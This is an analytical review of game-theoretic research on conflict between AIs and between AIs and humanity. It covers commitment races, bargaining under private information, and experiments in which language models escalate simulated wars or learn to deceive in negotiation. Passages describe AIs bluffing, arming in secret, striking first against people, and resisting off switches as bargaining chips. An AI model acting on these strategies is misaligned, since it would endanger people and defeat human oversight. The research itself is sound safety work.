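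An early AI might also be able to start a destructive conflict before it could design a successor, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee how its own reasoning might lead to a fight. It would be little better than people at solving these problems, and it could do more damage.

The third reason would apply even to mature AIs. Two AI civilizations in the far future might be so complex that the only way to learn how willing one was to fight would be to run resource-intensive simulations of it in many situations. Even then, the other side might be unable to check that the information it received was true.

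A partial remedy may leave AIs worse off than none. Clifton warns that a small improvement in credibility could lead agents to make more threats, increasing losses overall. He cites unpublished modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which outsiders can't check, but a simple example shows how this could happen.

Suppose an AI can threaten a target with a loss of 100 unless the target hands over something worth 20. The AI would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, and one target in five has committed never to give in. If targets think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI will follow through, they expect to lose only 10 by refusing, so they all refuse and the AI has no reason to make threats. If the chance rises to 30 percent, the expected loss is 30, and four targets in five give in. The threat is now worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 15.4 to the AI, so it threatens everyone and carries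 out the threat in 6 percent of cases. If it could also see which targets would never give in, it would threaten only the others and never have to follow through. Greater credibility without a matching gain in transparency therefore led to occasional disasters where there had been none.

### Bargaining without equilibrium

The formal results that favor settlement show that AIs can cooperate in equilibrium. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) models the period before the AIs know each other's policies and does not assume that they will reach an equilibrium.

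The model has two agents and two phases. In the first phase, each agent chooses a program that will bargain for it. For example, an agent's program might demand everything if it could prove that the rival's program would eventually agree, and otherwise fight rather than accept less than half. An agent can start with a partial commitment, such as a promise never to accept less than half, and choose the rest of its program later. It can also hand its later decisions to a successor, or spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit.

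Each agent also decides whether to look at its rival's commitments. An agent might refuse to look, to show the rival that early demands won't influence it. But the rival could do the same, and each would then choose its program without knowing the other's commitments.

The second phase begins when both agents know which program the other has chosen. The programs exchange demands and state what they will do if bargaining fails. They either reach compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones. If one program's final demand is 50 percent and the other's is 70, each does what it said it would do, which may mean going to war.

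DiGiovanni's model covers more kinds of agents than Clifton's list does, because it does not assume that the agents maximize expected utility, commit at the same moment, or have accurate beliefs about each other. But it leaves out private information, commitments that are only partly credible, and the choices of the developers who train the agents. It also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact. DiGiovanni offers the model as a starting point and hasn't yet derived results from it, so it describes how AIs could end up with clashing demands but not how often they would.

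### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't rule out conflict may still be able to make it less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies would have led to. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. Each country would keep its chance of winning, and both would avoid the destruction of war.

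An AI could also give its successor a surrogate goal, such as an aversion to anyone simulating clouds. If the successor takes a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat to what its maker cares about, a rival loses nothing by threatening to simulate clouds instead. If bargaining then fails, the rival carries out a harmless threat.

Agents must also be willing to replace a wasteful outcome with a better one. DiGiovanni and colleagues examine when expected utility maximizers would be willing to do so, in a setting where each agent submits a program that can read the others' programs. Their renegotiation programs first work out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If that result is wasteful, each program lists other results that it would accept and that are better for both sides. If the lists overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks a result from the overlap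 such that no other result there is better for both. Otherwise, the agents follow their original programs.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands half of the successor's values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using the device. They would still fight, but without destroying everything.

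DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent is willing to use a program that guarantees a floor. The floor is the worst result an agent could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, the floor is 1 for each side, so the employers would meet at the third slot instead of not meeting. In the example with hard and modest policies, the floor is 40 for each agent, so two hard agents would each get 40 instead of 20.

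This floor can be very low. If A and B can divide a territory in any proportion, the worst efficient result for A is to give B all of it. The theorem then protects A only from wars worse than complete surrender. A war worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B is above the floor, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no better guarantee is possible under their assumptions. Even if the agents renegotiate many times and improve the result each time, they may end up barely above the floor, because each makes tiny concessions in the hope that the other will eventually make a large one.

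The result also depends on the agents choosing their programs independently, knowing each other's payoffs and reading each other's code exactly. Each must believe that its rival won't punish it for offering to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that the main algorithm is flawed because it offers the floor even to rivals that respond to the floor by bargaining more aggressively. The group thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not yet confirmed it.

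Making conflict less damaging may also encourage agents to demand more. With a floor of 40, the hard policy in the earlier example is worth 60q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 20q, while the modest policy is still worth 40 + 10q. The hard policy is now better whenever there is any chance that the rival is modest. Two agents that would have split the resource equally might both demand 60 and end up with 40 each, so the floor would leave them 20 units worse off in total.

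To avoid this, an agent could bind itself to make the same demands it would have made without the remedy. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled exactly what this should mean. One version requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its rival agrees to renegotiate. A stricter version requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known from the start that its rival would refuse. Without a floor, an agent that thinks its rival equally likely to be hard or modest would be modest, since being modest is worth 45 and being hard is worth 40. If the floor led it to demand 60 from everyone, it would meet the first requirement but fail the second. Rivals might also struggle to verify what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.

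The group expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that early mistakes could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

### Would very capable agents wait?

Superintelligent agents should be able to foresee all of this. According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have no need to rush, because it can think for as long as it likes before looking at its rival's commitment. It would then choose a demand likely to be compatible with its rival's and back it with a graded penalty instead of all-out war.

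In the post's example, two agents dividing a pie each demand 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so together they lose only 6 percent of the pie. The losses grow quickly with larger demands. By the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60 percent would keep only 20 percent each, the same as they got by fighting in the earlier example.

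Graded penalties therefore work only if the agents' demands are already close, and more thinking may not bring them closer. An agent that waits to see its rival's demand loses the chance to influence it, but an agent that commits earlier has to guess what the demand will be. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), capable agents may not agree on what demand is fair, because the best way to bargain depends on the other party. Two AIs that have faced different rivals could learn different lessons, both correct for the rivals they had met. The post still predicts that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more rivals will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one.

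A few days after publishing the 2025 post, its author also came to doubt its argument. An agent might decide to give way to any rival that had locked in its demand without knowing that the agent would give way. This exception avoids a fight and seems harmless, since such a rival would have locked in its demand anyway. But if enough agents adopted it, rivals that locked in early would win again, and the race to lock in first would resume.

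## The view that the causes of human wars carry over to AI

Clifton and DiGiovanni look for causes of conflict that would remain even between AIs with excellent reasoning and the power to make binding commitments. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a nearer danger, that AI systems about as powerful as people might go to war with humanity for the same reasons that states go to war with each other. He thinks there is a significant chance of this because several things that help rival states keep the peace would be missing.

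Goldstein considers only AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason about an opponent's moves, and have roughly human levels of power. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain, just as a person who steps on an anthill doesn't negotiate with the ants. The AIs wouldn't need a government to go to war, since most wars today are civil wars and a loosely organized rebellion can start one.

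This limit makes his view compatible with the prediction that mature AIs would settle, because AIs may be able to fight before they have the tools to avoid it, as Clifton also warns.

### Disagreement about strength

In Goldstein's version of the bargaining model, war destroys a fixed fraction of the stake. If war destroys a fifth and A has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the stake to A. If both sides are too optimistic, there may be no bargaining range. In this example, that happens when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

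Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. A multiple-choice test score is a poor guide to the chance of winning a war. Human armies use familiar weapons and often face old enemies, but nobody has fought a war against AIs. Such a war might be over data and computer networks instead of land, and biological weapons might have no effect on the AIs. Developers also train AI systems instead of writing their strategies, so even the developers may not know what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation.

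Two sides that both find a war hard to predict might still agree on the odds, so Goldstein also explains why their estimates would differ. AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Both have reason to bluff, and a bluff is more likely to work when strength is hard to measure. People may also be overconfident because they think of AIs as obedient tools. A government that takes this view puts its chance of victory at 100 percent, so it accepts nothing less than 0.8 of the stake. An AI that gives itself only a 30 percent chance wants at least 0.24. They can't agree because their demands add up to 1.04 of a stake worth 1.

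The overconfidence part of the argument depends on a human mistake. Goldstein says that war could happen even if both sides played their best strategies, but a government that is certain of victory without good evidence is not playing its best strategy. His points about measurement and bluffing don't require anyone to be irrational.

### Sudden shifts in power

Goldstein's other main worry is the commitment problem that a rising power creates. If AIs keep getting stronger, people have a reason to attack while they still can, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival could grow stronger.

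He gives several reasons why AIs might gain power quickly. Developers can predictably improve AI models by using more data and computing power. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and AIs may eventually speed up the development of better AIs. Sudden jumps in power concern him most, because Fearon has argued that rational rivals may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually.

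Some bargains would shift the balance of power between people and an AI. For example, letting the AI improve itself a little would make it a stronger opponent in the next negotiation, while an off switch would make it a weaker one. Goldstein compares these disputes to the fight over the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the high ground would have given either side a decisive military advantage.

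### Limiting a war

A war between AIs and people might also be harder to contain. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side's payoff is 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it is more than 50 percent sure its enemy will do the same.

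Schelling argued that enemies often limit their wars by relying on focal points, which are limits that both sides notice and expect each other to respect, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when they protect something on both sides. But AIs might have no civilians whose safety they could trade for the safety of human civilians, and their data centers might be inside human cities.

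Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but it is easier to solve than the one facing Fearon's gunslingers. A gunslinger would want to shoot even if he knew his rival wouldn't, whereas a side in Goldstein's game does best by showing restraint if it expects its enemy to do the same. To avoid fighting, the two sides need a shared understanding, which they might reach by talking.

### Would the same causes operate between AIs?

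Goldstein's argument is about people and AIs, and only part of it applies when both sides are AIs.

| Cause of war between AIs and people | Would it operate between two AIs? |
|---|---|
| Strength is hard to measure | Yes, unless they can test or inspect each other |
| There are no earlier wars to learn from | Yes, at first |
| The sides interpret evidence differently | Less so if they are copies of one model, more so if their designs differ |
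| One side is growing stronger quickly | Yes, if it is improving faster than the other |
| People underestimate AIs | No, unless people are making the decisions |
| There are no matching civilians or territory | Probably less, since both may depend on data centers and copies of themselves |

The shift in power depends on how much faster one AI improves than the other. If both improve at the same rate, neither has to fear becoming relatively weaker. But if AIs can improve themselves, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and the AI that was behind would have a reason to attack early.

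Measures that protect people from AIs could also make AIs more likely to fight each other. Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different architectures, so that they would struggle to unite against humanity. But AIs that think very differently might struggle to agree about which of them would win a war. His proposals to measure capabilities better and limit their growth look more useful for preventing both kinds of conflict.

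*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* directly covers bargaining between AI agents. An agent may not know how much its rival values a deal, what the rival would get without one, or what the rival believes, so it faces the same trade-off as A in the earlier example.

The report cites a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. In general, no procedure that both would willingly join and answer honestly can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place. According to the report, such failures come from incentives, so general progress in AI probably would not fix them, but DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure devices might.

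### Language models choosing whether to attack

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two early experiments, both from 2024, on how AI models behave in conflicts. Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared resources, such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of imaginary countries, and all five escalated conflicts in some way, even from neutral starting conditions.

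Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a simpler test. In each round, two agents independently chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers. From best to worst, they were attacking an agent that did nothing, peace, both agents attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

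Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Games could last up to ten rounds, but he told the agents only that the number of rounds was unknown. He then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. Each model played 20 games in each condition, making 80 games per condition and 320 in all. The table gives the share that ended in war, with the rates for individual models calculated from the changes he reports for each.

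| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known last round | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

When both agents know that round ten is the last, game theory predicts that they will attack in round one. In round ten, neither has later rounds to protect, so both should attack. Knowing this, neither has a reason to wait in round nine, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Some models explained their attacks this way, and 60 of the 80 games in this condition ended in the first round. With three agents, each had to trust two others instead of one, and most wars involved more than one attacker.

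The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Agents could read each other's messages only from the following round, but 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 with them started in round one. Agents with messages available were therefore more peaceful before they had read any. They may have held back because they expected to talk later, or because the mention of messages made the game look more cooperative.

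### What the attack game leaves out

Chupilkin's game has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both prefer peace to mutual attack. The agents have no stake to divide, so they can't make or reject offers, and neither has private information about its strength. The game therefore tests whether agents can trust each other without binding promises, which is the gunslingers' problem. It provides little evidence about whether they could find a settlement if they could bargain and enforce the result.

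The prompt also leaves out how much worse war is than peace and whether the benefits of peaceful rounds add up, both of which a rational player would need to know. An agent that assumes the benefits add up has a reason to be patient, while an agent that only tries to avoid the worst outcome has a reason to attack. Sonnet wrote about preserving a stream of future benefits, whereas GPT-5 wrote about avoiding the worst payoff. Some of the difference between them may come from what they assumed about the missing information.

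Chupilkin found that the three changes had broadly the same effects across models, but he used one basic prompt and didn't test other wordings. The models may also have learned textbook answers to such games from their training data. He warns against treating the results as evidence of how states would behave or the models' written reasoning as a direct view of how they decide.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models shared network resources and competed as producers in a market. They tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, but the results depended on the prompt, the context and the model.

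### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models in a much more complex conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

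At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a random accident built into the simulation escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

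Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all its games against other models. With one, it escalated much further and won 75 percent of its games. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario had its own deadline or none.

The models also reasoned like leaders in Goldstein's account of shifting power. In every scenario about a rising and a declining state, they argued for acting before the balance changed. But that argument came partly from the rising power's instructions, which said its opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, so a model trying to win had little to gain from a compromise that left both better off.

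Payne and Chupilkin got different results about which models are dangerous. In Chupilkin's game, Sonnet was the most peaceful model and GPT-5 attacked most often. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude Sonnet 4 escalated aggressively and GPT-5.2 held back. The experiments used different versions of some models, but the reversal suggests that neither measured a fixed tendency toward war.

### Bargaining with private information

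Bargaining experiments come closer to Fearon's model because there is something to divide. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied negotiations between language models in which each side knew things the other didn't. A separate model that knew all the facts judged how honest the negotiators were and how readily they believed false claims. Across several training setups, models learned to deceive when reinforcement learning rewarded them for getting better deals.

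The result supports Fearon's point about incentives to misrepresent. Training an AI to bargain well may be enough to make it dishonest, even if nobody designs it to be. Its rivals would then have reason to doubt its claims.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) covers negotiations between a buyer and a seller who each have a secret limit price. Stronger models did about equally well whatever the value of the goods. Weaker models improved only with expensive goods, where the gap between the two limits (the bargaining range, in the bargaining model) was wider, so bad strategy did less harm.

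Some evidence also suggests that language models are more agreeable than people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, cites an experiment in which they were more inclined than human negotiators to reach agreement. This increased the total gains but may have led to a less equal split.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code, an ability that could help make promises between AIs believable. They gave models the code of 239 programs written to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced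 every name in the code with a meaningless one. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

An error rate of 12 percent matters when a mistake can start a war. Suppose two programs each cooperate only if they judge the other to be cooperative, and each judges correctly 88 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right only about 77 percent of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read their opponents' code. The agents repeatedly rewrote their programs after seeing the ones their opponents had used. Some aimed only for a high score, some were also told not to deceive or exploit, and others were told to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

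The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which allows both good and bad equilibria. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximized their scores took over.

### Do more capable models settle more often?

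These experiments don't show a clear trend toward peace as models become more capable. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 ended up at war 96.3 percent of the time, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 75 percent of the time. This compares only two models, and the game may reward fighting. When the last round is known, attacking is the textbook answer, so a model that reasons better should attack more reliably. In the trade experiments, stronger models seem to bargain better, and reasoning models were also among the best at predicting what programs would do.

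Even a clear trend toward settlement would be hard to interpret. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so a model might settle because it gives in too easily. Reinforcement learning that rewards better deals could then remove this tendency. A model that always settles may also be bargaining badly, since A in the earlier worked case did best on average by risking war.

A more informative experiment would compare how often AI agents fight with how often rational agents would fight in the same game, and then let the AI agents prove their hidden costs. If they stopped fighting, that would support Clifton's optimism about disclosure. Researchers could then let the same agents make binding commitments before learning each other's demands. If they started fighting again, that would support his warning about incompatible commitments.

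## Whether every rational cause of war is a failure of commitment

Much of the disagreement about whether advanced AIs would fight depends on how many causes of war are commitment problems. If all of them are, AIs that can bind themselves to any promise have no rational reason to fight. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell comes close to concluding that they all are. He argues that an indivisible stake, one of Fearon's three explanations for war, is a commitment problem, and that Fearon's examples of commitment problems all work in the same way. But he keeps private information as a separate explanation.

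### Drawing lots

Suppose A and B both want a holy site that only one of them can hold. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy 20 percent of the site's value. As a fraction of that value, war is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Neither will give up the site for nothing, so there seems to be no settlement that both prefer to war.

Powell answers that they could draw lots, with a 60 percent chance for A. Each side would have the same chance of getting the site as in a war, but nothing would be destroyed, so the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. However complicated the conflict is, if both sides agree on the odds, a war amounts to a lottery with damage, and both would prefer the same lottery without the damage. Powell adds that this is true even of sides that like to gamble.

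Fearon had already mentioned drawing lots as one way to make a stake divisible. Powell argues that a suitable lottery always exists, so indivisibility alone can never explain a war. The real obstacle is that the loser may not accept the result. The side that loses the draw gets nothing, while attacking would still be worth 0.48 to A or 0.32 to B. Each side can foresee that the other would fight after losing, so the draw can't settle the dispute. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties would rather pay for an arbitrator than for a trial, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

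The kind of merger Scott Alexander describes would solve this, because the AI that lost the draw would already have handed its resources to the joint successor.

### Promises that must survive a shift in power

A shift in power creates a similar difficulty, because one side must keep a promise after it has lost its reason to do so. Suppose A and B divide a stake worth 1 in every round, and both value each round at 0.9 times the one before. The stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Either side can start a war at any time. The winner takes the entire stream from then on, but the war destroys a tenth of its value, leaving 9. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war in this round, but only a 20 percent chance in any later round.

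If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and B expects 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. If A waits, B can expect to get 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 by fighting in the next round, so B will not settle for less. A can then get at most the whole stake in this round and everything above 7.2 from the next round on, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 7.2) = 3.52. If B is the better bargainer and keeps the whole benefit of avoiding war, A gets only 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62. In both cases A does better by attacking.

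A binding promise would prevent the war. If B could bind itself to let A have 0.7 of the stake in every round, peace would be worth 7 to A and 3 to B, and both would prefer it to fighting now. Any fixed share for A between 0.63 and 0.73 would also work. But if B can't bind itself, it will have to choose in the next round between keeping the promise, which is worth 3, and attacking, which is worth 7.2. A knows B would attack, so it attacks first. This leaves B 0.3 worse off than it would have been if it had been bound to the 0.7 split.

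Powell's general condition is that the sides will fight if power shifts in a single round by more than they would save by staying at peace. Here the value of what B can take by force rises by 0.9 × 7.2 − 2.7 = 3.78, while peace saves only 10 − 9 = 1. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of victory fell from 70 to 20 percent in seven equal steps, one per round, B could let A have nearly the whole stake in the meantime. Peace would then be worth up to about 6.5 to A, slightly more than war. If the same fall took six rounds or fewer, even giving A everything until the shift ended would not be enough to keep A from fighting.

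Powell finds the same mechanism behind wars that start because striking first gives an advantage. A side that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so loses power as if the rival had suddenly grown stronger. The advantage doesn't have to be large. Suppose war destroys a tenth of the stake, and two equal rivals each win 56 percent of the time if they strike first and 44 percent of the time if the other does. Striking first is then worth 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the stake to each. No division can give both sides that much, so at least one will attack.

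The third case is a stake that makes its owner stronger. Fearon showed in a later model that rivals can bargain peacefully over such a stake if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, because one side can then give ground gradually. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts the balance abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell finds that the size of the shift needed depends on who makes the offers. If the dissatisfied side makes them, and both sides are patient enough, any abrupt shift can lead to war. If its opponent makes them, and war would destroy a tenth of the stake, the shift has to be at least 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. Letting an AI improve itself, one of the concessions Goldstein discusses, could easily change its chance of winning by more than that.

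Between AIs, a promise may be needed because B will grow stronger by rewriting itself or building a successor. The promise would then also have to bind the rewritten B or the successor.

### Fighting to play for time

A commitment problem can arise even if power doesn't shift. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, model wars that take time, during which each side keeps whatever it holds. They give the example of the Tamil Tigers, who ran a state of their own for more than two decades before losing their war against the Sri Lankan government. For a side that cares mainly about the near future, a war it expects to lose may be a good way to hold on to territory for a while.

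Suppose B holds 80 percent of a territory and would keep it throughout a war lasting three rounds, after which A would have an 80 percent chance of winning the whole territory. Each round of fighting costs each side 0.05. A values each round at 0.95 of the one before, whereas B values it at only 0.6. Under Spaniel and colleagues' formulas, A will not accept a permanent share of less than about 0.71, and B will not accept less than about 0.63. These shares add up to more than the whole territory, so A and B fight even though both have complete information and neither is gaining strength.

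Both would be better off if B kept its 80 percent of the territory for three rounds and only 20 percent after that. On average, this has the same result as the war, without the cost of fighting. But when the handover came due, B would do better to go to war, so A refuses the deal. Spaniel and colleagues compare this to a dispute over an indivisible stake, which a binding lottery would solve just as a binding handover date would solve this one. They also find that peace prevails if the two sides are equally patient, or if the war would end at once or never.

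AIs might well differ in patience. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within months could have less reason to care about the distant future than a rival that expected to last. A government facing an election could be in the same position. Binding promises would also deal with this cause of war.

### Secrets that contracts cannot remove

Private information can make bargaining fail even between parties who can enforce any contract they sign. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that a buyer and a seller with secret valuations will in general miss some worthwhile sales unless an outsider subsidizes them.

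For example, suppose the good is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, and all four combinations are equally likely. A sale is worthwhile in three of them, with a gain of 100 in one and 20 in each of the other two, so the average gain across all four is 35.

A buyer who values the good at 20 can buy only from a seller who values it at 0, so this buyer gets the good half the time and pays at most 20 on average when it does. A buyer who values the good at 100 could pretend to value it at 20 and gain at least 80 half the time, or 40 on average. The procedure must therefore let this buyer gain at least 40 by being honest. By the same reasoning, a seller who values the good at 0 must also gain at least 40. Each of these types turns up half the time, so the buyer and seller must together gain at least 20 + 20 = 40 on average, but the sales create only 35. Someone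 outside the deal must pay the missing 5, or some worthwhile sales will fail.

If the buyer and seller could both prove what the good was worth to them, neither could misstate its value, and they could split the gain from every worthwhile sale. Better enforcement wouldn't help here, since they already honor their contracts.

War differs from trade in that both sides know from the start that some settlement would be better, because fighting is always wasteful. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), ask whether any bargaining procedure could then guarantee peace. They use the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure at once. Any equilibrium outcome of a complicated negotiation can also be reached in a simple one, in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple negotiation of this kind can guarantee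 peace, no negotiation can.

The answer depends on what the sides are hiding. If they are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, an arbitrator can guarantee peace by offering each side a share equal to its chance of victory, like the mediator's even split in the earlier worked case. But under this kind of uncertainty, any procedure that guarantees peace must offer a state the same terms on average whatever its costs, since a reluctant state could otherwise safely claim to be resolute and get better terms. So a state can gain from being resolute only under a procedure that sometimes leads to war.

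Hidden strength can make it impossible to guarantee peace. In the earlier example, A will accept no less than 0.4 and a strong B no less than 0.7, which add up to more than the stake. Fey and Ramsay's condition implies that a procedure can guarantee peace in this example only if the combined cost of war is at least 0.3. The combined cost is 0.2, so an outsider would have to add 0.1 to the stake. The general result still holds if settlements can waste part of the stake, which *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2008) allows for.

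Fey and Ramsay assume that each side can reject the final terms and fight. Their result would still hold under a binding treaty if B already knew its own strength, because a strong B would refuse to sign anything worth less than 0.7 to it. But before B learns whether it is strong, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both would bind themselves to an equal split. Commitment can therefore replace proof of strength if the sides commit before either has private information about its strength. Two AI developers might be able to do this before training systems whose strength they can't yet predict, but it is too late for two AIs that already know how strong they are.

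These AIs would need some way to prove what they know. An agent may find it easier to prove how many weapons it has than how much it would suffer from a war. If the proof would expose a weakness, they would also need the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose, which relies on binding promises. So private information reduces to a commitment problem only for agents that can already verify each other's claims.

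Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the trade result depends on both parties valuing each extra unit of money as much as the last. If the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough, they can trade efficiently despite having private information. An AI with resource-linear utility would not benefit from this exception, because it values each extra unit of resources as much as the last.

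States may go to war even with perfect information. In the standard models of private information, a state that learned everything about its rival would always rather make enough concessions to satisfy the rival than fight. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of the Second World War. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became convinced that he wanted a free hand in eastern Europe, which it wasn't willing to give him.

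One objection is that Hitler was also uncertain, since he repeatedly hoped that Britain would back down. Powell accepts that this may explain why the war began in 1939 instead of a few years later. But he points out that in the summer of 1940 there was little left to be uncertain about, and Hitler attacked Britain because it was standing firm. If Powell is right, two AIs that showed each other their plans could discover a good reason to fight, and only a binding promise would then help.

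### When a side chooses to grow stronger

The opposite argument is that information is the more basic problem. Powell's condition covers shifts in power from any cause, but states usually gain military strength by deciding to build it. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro argue that when power shifts because of such decisions, commitment problems lead to war only if there is also an information problem.

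In the earlier example, suppose B will grow stronger only if it builds a new weapon, and that A would see it start building. A would attack at once, since war is worth 6.3 to it and waiting is worth at most 3.52. B would then get 2.7. If B builds nothing and accepts 0.3 of the stake in every round, it gets 3. So B doesn't build the weapon, and there is no war, even though B still can't make a binding promise.

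If A can't see what B is doing, B may be tempted to build in secret. It could take 0.3 of the stake now and gain 7.2 from the next round on, which is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.78. If A keeps to the agreed division, it gets 7 if B isn't building and at most 0.7 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.22 if B is. A does better by attacking once it thinks B is more than about 19 percent likely to be building, so it may attack a rival that has no weapon and never meant to build one. Spaniel and colleagues also distinguish these wars, which they trace to imperfect information about arming, from the ones Powell explains.

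States may even create this uncertainty on purpose. In the models of *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, two states that begin with no private information invest in military capacity before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain of its exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. An AI that could prove its strength might still prefer to build it in secret.

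Powell's argument and Debs and Monteiro's can both be right because they start from different assumptions about whether a shift in power can be prevented. A shift that is certain to come can cause a war between fully informed rivals. If the shift depends on a choice that rivals can observe, the threat of attack may be enough to prevent it. For AIs, a large training run is probably such a choice, and rivals might be able to detect it. An ability that appears without warning partway through training is not, so AIs couldn't rely on watching each other to prevent every dangerous shift.

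### What commitment leaves unsolved

The table separates the causes of war that full commitment would remove from those it would not, assuming that agents with the same information agree about the odds of victory.

| Cause of war | Would the power to make binding promises remove it? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Indivisible stake | Yes, because the loser would have to accept a lottery | Giving up control of the stake before the draw |
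| Shift in power | Yes, if the promise still binds after the shift | Slowing the shift, or watching for it if it is a choice |
| First-strike advantage | Yes | Making surprise attacks less effective |
| Stalling | Yes, through a binding handover date | Fighting that would end quickly |
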